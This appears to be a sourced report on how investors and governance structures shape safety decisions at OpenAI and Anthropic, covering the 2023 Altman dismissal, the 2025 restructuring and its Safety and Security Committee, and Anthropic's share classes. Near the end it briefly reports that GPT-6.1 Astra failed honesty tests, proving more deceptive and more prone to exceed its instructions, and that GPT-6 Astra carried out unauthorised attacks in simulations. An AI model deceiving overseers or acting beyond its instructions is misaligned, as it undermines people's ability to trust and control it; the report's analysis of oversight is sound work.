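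The defence works only if OpenAI had to build the most advanced models itself, which its charter says it must do to influence how AI affects society. The business scholars Legenvre and Autio argue that OpenAI was never meant to be a purely open-source group, and that its founders mainly wanted to stop a few large technology companies from controlling AI. If they are right, secrecy can seem reasonable as a way to keep building the most advanced models, although relying on Microsoft fits poorly with the aim of limiting large technology companies' power. The defence is less convincing to anyone who thinks a smaller laboratory could have done useful safety research in public.

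In either case, the defence explains why OpenAI took the money but gives no reason to think the money left its publishing decisions unaffected. TIGR, the genomics laboratory, also accepted limits on publication in return for money, but the limits lasted a year at most, while OpenAI set no date for publishing GPT-3.

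## Why was OpenAI's board unable to keep Sam Altman out in 2023?

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. On November 16, 2023, four of the nonprofit board's six members signed a document removing him as chief executive, and told him the next day. Their legal position was strong. The bylaws let a majority of directors act without notice or a formal meeting. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission, which investors had agreed came first. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Yet within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned.

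Much of what is now public about those days comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

### The directors' complaints

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It had relied partly on a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year. He waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in 2023.

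The other three directors who voted to remove Altman were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Toner gave examples of the board's complaints on a podcast the following year. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

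Two of the complaints concerned safety reviews. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board meant to review new models before release. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India before that review as a red flag for the directors. The other complaint was about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need a review. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model was reviewed anyway, according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

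At the trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, which conflicts with Murati's testimony. Their nonprofit expert, David Schizer, said a board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati is right, the incident damaged trust in Altman, but OpenAI did not release an unreviewed model.

The memo's evidence was mostly secondhand. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted he had not spoken to Kwon or to several other people it named. He testified that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review of GPT-4 Turbo, though he had thought he knew at the time.

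McCauley testified that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site. Honesty therefore mattered a great deal to the directors, since part-time directors can't stop a risky release if they first hear of it on social media.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors chose Mira Murati as interim chief executive and told her on Thursday night. On Friday, November 17, she called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, and the head of research both quit within hours. Over the weekend the venture capital firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global pressed for Altman's return. The firms had no vote, but Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and the dismissal put it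 at risk.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that he did not think these circumstances qualified.

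That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the others were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify. One could have been the need for Microsoft's approval. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over mergers and other major decisions, which it still held in 2025. The board could replace the chief executive by itself, but it probably needed Microsoft's consent to merge with another laboratory.

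On Sunday, Murati tried to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. She answered, "Directionally very bad," according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). She also told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit.

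Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that the company was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the two men now worked at Microsoft. Altman, however, was still trying to return to OpenAI. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, so the board lost the support of the insider who had written its main evidence. OpenAI's investors still hoped that day that Altman would return if the directors resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

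On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board and texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of the candidates. Nadella rejected two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. He testified at the trial that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported. The texts also show that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. The software executive Bret Taylor also joined, and D'Angelo kept his seat. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

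### Microsoft's leverage

OpenAI developed and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, but Microsoft did not need to threaten to switch those computers off. It had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough money to pay OpenAI's staff, who could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. GeekWire's account of the court documents mentions no such threat, and Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

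Nadella had said on a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Asked about this at the trial, he said he meant the technology, which would still be available if OpenAI imploded. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director close to Musk, took the remark to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Even on Nadella's reading, OpenAI's board needed Microsoft much more than Microsoft needed the board.

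Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. It had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, and Nadella testified that it had taken on "a massive dependency", as GeekWire reported. He did not particularly want to hire OpenAI's staff, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion, including matching their unvested shares. He most feared that they would go to a competitor.

### Why the employees signed

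The $25 billion comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, although their individual stakes must have varied widely. If Microsoft kept its promise, an employee deciding whether to sign the letter faced these prospects:

| Choice | If Altman returned | If Altman stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The share sale would probably go ahead | A job at Microsoft and a comparable stake |
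| Do not sign | The share sale would probably go ahead | Shares in a company that most colleagues might leave |

Signing was financially safe in either case, and it was also the obvious choice for someone who admired Altman or thought the board had acted unfairly. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of why people signed.

OpenAI has denied that money motivated the letter, and an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend partly supports this. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman their loyalty and said they would resign. According to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott emailed colleagues early on Sunday morning to explain the crisis. If the remark comes from that email, many employees had threatened to quit before Microsoft publicly offered them jobs, although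 they already knew that the share sale was in danger.

Some employees had another reason. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he supported Altman's return because he feared OpenAI would be destroyed. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra. He denied worrying about his own shares at the time, but his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth.

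OpenAI's denial is therefore too strong. Loyalty and fear that the company would collapse probably motivated many employees, but the pending share sale also gave them a large financial reason to want Altman back. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave much easier to carry out.

### Who gained from his return

Altman got his job back but had to accept an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, and he and Brockman stayed off the new board at first. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he then rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report. Employees were able to sell their shares in February 2024.

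Microsoft kept its partner without having to spend the $25 billion. It had a lot to protect, since in January 2023 it had projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion it was investing in OpenAI. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested as a director, joined the board in March 2024. The directors who dismissed Altman gained the investigation and his temporary absence from the board, but D'Angelo was the only one of them who remained a director and could use either.

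### Did investors override a safety decision?

Many people saw the dismissal as an attempt to slow OpenAI down. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported this view. The reporting described deep disagreements inside the company over how fast to commercialize and how cautious to be.

Investors had pushed for revenue. In notes from 2022, Murati wrote that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was to reach $100 million in revenue, and she complained to Altman of "constant panic" and pressure to "do it fast". She testified that Altman had told her the revenue goal was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

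The four directors did not dismiss Altman for refusing to delay a particular release. Toner testified that they dismissed him for a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, not for any single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Murati called her own criticisms "completely management related", and Shear said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. In an internal memo, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap ruled out OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" as the cause, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2023). But Lightcap wanted Altman back and had reason to play down a safety dispute. Toner's testimony is harder to discount because defending a specific safety measure would have made her look better.

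Microsoft's offer and the threat to the share sale therefore seem to have helped reverse a decision about who should run OpenAI. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that investors overrode a safety decision, which hasn't been shown. The decision still mattered for safety, because the directors had concluded they couldn't oversee the company under a chief executive they didn't trust. Campbell worried that their replacements had less experience of safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

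The directors also weakened their own position. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade the directors, did not tell her staff about them. She said the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind". If Murati had publicly defended the decision, more staff might have accepted it.

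### What the power to dismiss was worth

The directors could have refused to give way, as Toner's remark about letting OpenAI be destroyed implied, and no investor had a vote to stop them. In Weiss's example of a start-up whose only investor threatens to withdraw, closing the company at least keeps an unsafe product off the market. Closing OpenAI would not have done this, because much of the staff would have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to stockholders and have no duty to OpenAI's charitable mission.

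To keep Altman out, the board needed enough employees who would work for a new chief executive, a supplier willing to keep providing computing power, and probably a way to replace the money staff expected from the share sale. The bylaws gave it none of these. The board could have tried to arrange them beforehand, but it gave Murati less than a day's notice and left her to tell Microsoft.

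## What did investors' conditions change at OpenAI after 2023?

Investors' conditions helped end the limit on their profits at OpenAI. They did not end the nonprofit's control of the company. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control, but it dropped the plan after two state attorneys general intervened. There is much weaker evidence that investors' conditions changed how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

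### The money and its deadlines

In October 2024, less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital, which had pressed for his return, led the round. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't complete its planned change to a for-profit company within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, a business newsletter citing documents the New York Times had seen, wrote that the investment would instead turn into debt. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, only some investors could renegotiate or take their money back.

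In any of these versions, OpenAI could have owed money it could hardly spare. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At that rate, $6.6 billion would cover about 16 months of losses.

ITPro also reported that Thrive could invest another $1 billion the following year, at the same valuation, if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal. Of the reported terms, this one gave OpenAI the most direct reason to release products sooner, but $1 billion was much less than SoftBank offered a few months later.

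In March 2025, SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, but the commitment would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by about the end of that year. The whole round would probably have shrunk by less than $20 billion, because SoftBank planned to bring in other investors for up to $10 billion and would have let them add to the smaller sum. A CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia put the reduced round at $30 billion. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, counted $26.6 billion at risk across two funding rounds. That total would have been $16.6 billion if the other investors had still paid.

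In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI admitted that its investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". It also wrote that other investors had been put off because its structure did not offer them or its employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". This complaint was about what investors would own and did not mention who controlled the company.

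### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's December 2024 plan went further than that complaint required. It proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said that investors needed "conventional equity" at this scale of funding, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Since 2019, however, OpenAI had presented putting the mission ahead of investors' returns as one of the structure's main protections.

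OpenAI's restructuring plan drew scrutiny and opposition. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned that a well-funded nonprofit on the side might leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In February 2025, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid that OpenAI called a sham. That spring, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. It noted that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit safeguards were important to the mission, and asked why they had become obstacles to it a year later.

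On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice described the two officials' role more strongly in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), saying OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting."

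The reversal tested what investors needed. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank's deal had at first required OpenAI to become fully for-profit, but that Altman said the deal was still on track. According to Fortune, he also told reporters that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but that the new plan was "well over the bar". PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quoted him describing investors as "happy to continue to fund us". SoftBank's published condition, however, had covered only the division of profits. According to SoftBank, it paid in full that December, and other investors put in $11 billion, more than planned.

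Investors were therefore willing to pay even if the nonprofit kept control, but nobody tested whether they would have paid with the profit cap in place. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Obsolete found this unconvincing because the cap would take money from investors only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. If that had become unlikely, investors would have had little reason to care about the cap. Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, doubted that a cap of 100 times the investment made raising money any harder. He thought the real purpose of the restructuring was to escape the duty to benefit humanity.

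The removal of the cap is a documented case of investors' influence. OpenAI had praised the cap publicly, SoftBank made at least $10 billion conditional on changing it, and OpenAI told a state official that its funding required structural changes. OpenAI's managers probably wanted the change too, since they were already planning a restructuring when they accepted the 2024 terms. Investors are only a plausible cause of the attempt to end nonprofit control, since the managers had their own reason to want it after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023.

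### What investors gained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no limit on their value, which made a stock market listing much easier. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, received 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

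Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the December plan:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No, directors would balance the two | On safety and security only |
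| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a possible bonus in shares |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

How much money the cap would have kept from investors depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Obsolete used one economist's assumptions about AGI, which would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or under $309 billion. A 27% stake would be worth $8.3 trillion if Microsoft kept its whole stake and OpenAI issued no more shares. These numbers are extreme, but the cap was meant for extreme outcomes, and Altman had once said that no single group of investors should capture so much.

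The nonprofit will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The value of its 26% stake implies that the company was worth about $500 billion, so tenfold growth would mean about $5 trillion. Obsolete quotes a report that the extra shares could then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history and argued that control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company. His argument about control is weaker than his complaint about the cap, because the nonprofit kept some control.

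Investors got neither the right to appoint directors nor a board that could weigh their returns against safety. They also accepted continued supervision by two attorneys general, which the December plan would have largely ended.

### What California's attorney general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not going to court to block OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2025, they had written to the company's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and called the deaths "unacceptable". According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed, though Altman said he had promised the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to make that threat.

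The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware's terms are much the same. Paragraph 2 gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. It holds these powers through its Class N stock. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, except in some acquisitions, issue other stock that can elect directors. An investor therefore can't simply buy board seats.

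Paragraph 8 requires the company's charter to include a clause much stricter than ordinary PBC law. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial returns. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model would not have to argue that the delay is good for the company's long-run value or weigh it against investors' losses.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release, even if the model's measured risk is low enough for release under OpenAI's own rules. It can therefore act on a danger that the tests were not designed to find.

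The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the same information as its directors, including any additional information they are given on safety. This addresses a problem from 2023, when directors said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

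Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a significant cut in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The paragraph does not give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is long enough to ask a court to intervene. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

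### Who decides what counts as safety

The memorandum does not define a "safety or security issue", although much of the protection depends on the term. Decisions by the SSC count as such issues automatically. On matters the committee has not taken up, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests only if they recognise that safety is at stake. A proposal to release a model without a required test clearly qualifies. A budget that gives safety researchers fewer computers, or a launch date that leaves testers a week, could look like ordinary business. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not clearly cover lobbying either. A board document from September 2024 sets out the SSC's full powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the group wrote its statement.

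The two boards also had nearly the same members. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board, so if the nonprofit board had dismissed the company's directors, its members would mostly have been removing themselves. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second nonprofit director not sit on the company's board, and paragraph 21 requires yearly training for those who hold both roles. Training can remind directors which duty applies, but someone who approved a launch plan as a company director may still be reluctant to reject it as a nonprofit director.

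Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, interprets the overlap differently. He says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that less agreeable replacements could harm investors badly. The main concern in *Not For Private Gain* is that the directors will be too loyal to the company. Both could be right at different times, since the nonprofit's board has a great deal of power and its members decide when to use it.

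Other stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the nonprofit holding 26%, they would need about 90% of the remaining votes if every share had one vote. That would have to include Microsoft's votes, because Microsoft and the nonprofit together held 53%. Removal is therefore unlikely for now. If it did happen, the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Removal would become easier as OpenAI issued new shares and diluted the nonprofit's stake. At 20%, for example, the others would need 83% of the remaining votes.

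Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups, which found that three directors OpenAI called independent ran businesses that were its customers or could benefit from its success. The nonprofit also has a financial interest in rapid growth, because its extra shares depend on it. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards releasing models quickly.

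In 2023, the nonprofit's board lacked employees and a computing supplier willing to stand by an unpopular decision, and none of these terms provides them. Halting a release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and staff might accept it more readily, especially if safety researchers asked for it. But the SSC would still depend on the company's employees to run the tests and explain the results. Not For Private Gain recommended giving the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

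### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and to send $150 billion to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing.

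The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as filed too late. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding.

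Neither the verdict nor the attorneys general settled whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise to its donors. California agreed not to object as long as OpenAI had given accurate information and kept to the terms, but it reserved its other rights. Legal experts had told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission, but no court has ruled on that argument.

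### Safety research and testing times

OpenAI's best-known broken promise on safety came before the investors' conditions. In July 2023 the company said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never provided the promised share.

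The complaints about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the same month, were that safety testing had been rushed. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

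In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test OpenAI's newest models, whereas one tester had six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be partly true, but some dangers take time to find even when the standard tests run quickly.

The conditions investors set in October 2024 can't have caused the broken computing promise or the rushed tests of GPT-4o, since both came earlier. OpenAI already had investors and a revenue goal when those happened, so financial pressure in general remains a plausible cause. The shorter tests of 2025 came at about the time of SoftBank's deal, but OpenAI could meet that deal's published condition without releasing any model. Competition explains the hurry at least as well as the deal does.

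Under the 2025 terms, the SSC could order a longer test of a model like GPT-4o, and the directors could not cite lost sales as a reason to refuse. It is much less clear whether the committee could make the company commit a fifth of its computing power to research that might take years to produce anything useful.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the failed tests included tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions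 to finish a task.

The decision was probably expensive. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Partly for this reason, he dismissed the suspicion that OpenAI was only trying to attract attention. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions, so it could recover some of the cost.

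Jackson describes the choice as OpenAI's own and "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government made it. He mentions Jain but not the SSC. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or managers may have expected it to refuse approval. They might also have shelved the model without any committee. The case shows that OpenAI could give up revenue for safety after taking investors' money, which counts against the view that the restructuring made this impossible.

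It is weaker evidence on whether the SSC can overrule the company, because there is no public sign that Altman, Microsoft or any other powerful investor wanted to release the model. A harder test would be a model that the managers wanted to sell but the SSC did not. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, might have been such a test. OpenAI released it under the same structure, and Britain's AI Security Institute later found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders can't tell whether the SSC had doubts about that release.

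Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, had joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC less than three weeks before the cancellation. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If he stays off the company's board, his appointment meets Delaware's requirement for a second separate director. California's slightly different wording calls for a director who was already serving in October 2025.

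### Changes before a share listing

The committee relies on safety staff to tell it about problems, and several of them left in 2026. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

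OpenAI later dismissed three other safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press. This is only their account, but if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the SSC could keep all its powers and still hear about dangers too late.

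OpenAI made these staff changes while moving towards a stock market listing, which investors want because it would let them sell their shares easily. SoftBank agreed to invest more in 2026, and a listing could bring forward the date of one of its payments, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*. This gives OpenAI a modest financial reason to list sooner, but it does not show that investors asked for the staff changes. Managers who thought safety work belonged closer to research could equally have initiated them.

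Fried thinks OpenAI could next try to change its structure if it struggles to list its shares at a good price. He told Gioino that it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms. OpenAI could not make that change alone. The memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and California's attorney general agree in writing.

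## Can Anthropic's shareholders override its safety decisions?

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't directly override its safety decisions, because they can't elect any director whom the founders jointly oppose. The seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) together choose the whole board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October 2026 registration statement that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. Anthropic's protection against investors therefore depends mostly on its co-founders.

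These founders are large investors themselves. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $83 per share that the public paid in November, each stake is worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

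### Who elects the directors

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. Class A is one of five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
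| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most questions that stockholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trust elects the other four.

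A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share, including the founders' own, might own more than half of the company but would have 49.9% of the general vote against the founders' 50.1%. The founders' candidates would win all three general seats and the trust would fill the other four, so the buyer would elect no directors. Newly issued shares would not help, because they do not dilute the Class F vote. Anthropic told investors in the filing that Class A holders generally could not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

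A buyer with all of Class A would have more voting power if the founders disagreed. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders control the Class F vote. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the buyer would in effect have the whole general vote. The Class F share also disappears if the founders' jointly owned company has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

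| Situation | Buyer's effective share of the general vote | Directors the buyer could elect |
|---|---|---|
| At least four founders agree | 49.9% | 0 of 7 |
| The founders are deadlocked | 100% | 3 of 7 |
| The Class F share has gone | 100% | 3 of 7, over several years |

The last row takes several years because the board will then be staggered, with three-year terms, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. Even a buyer who waited would face four directors the trust had chosen.

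### What the trust can and can't do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees whose power to choose directors was meant to grow over time. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own, the same number as the founders.

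For most of 2026, the trust's directors were not a majority of those serving on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three trust directors in office in early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. There were three other directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Narasimhan joined only in April, so the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for at most about six weeks.

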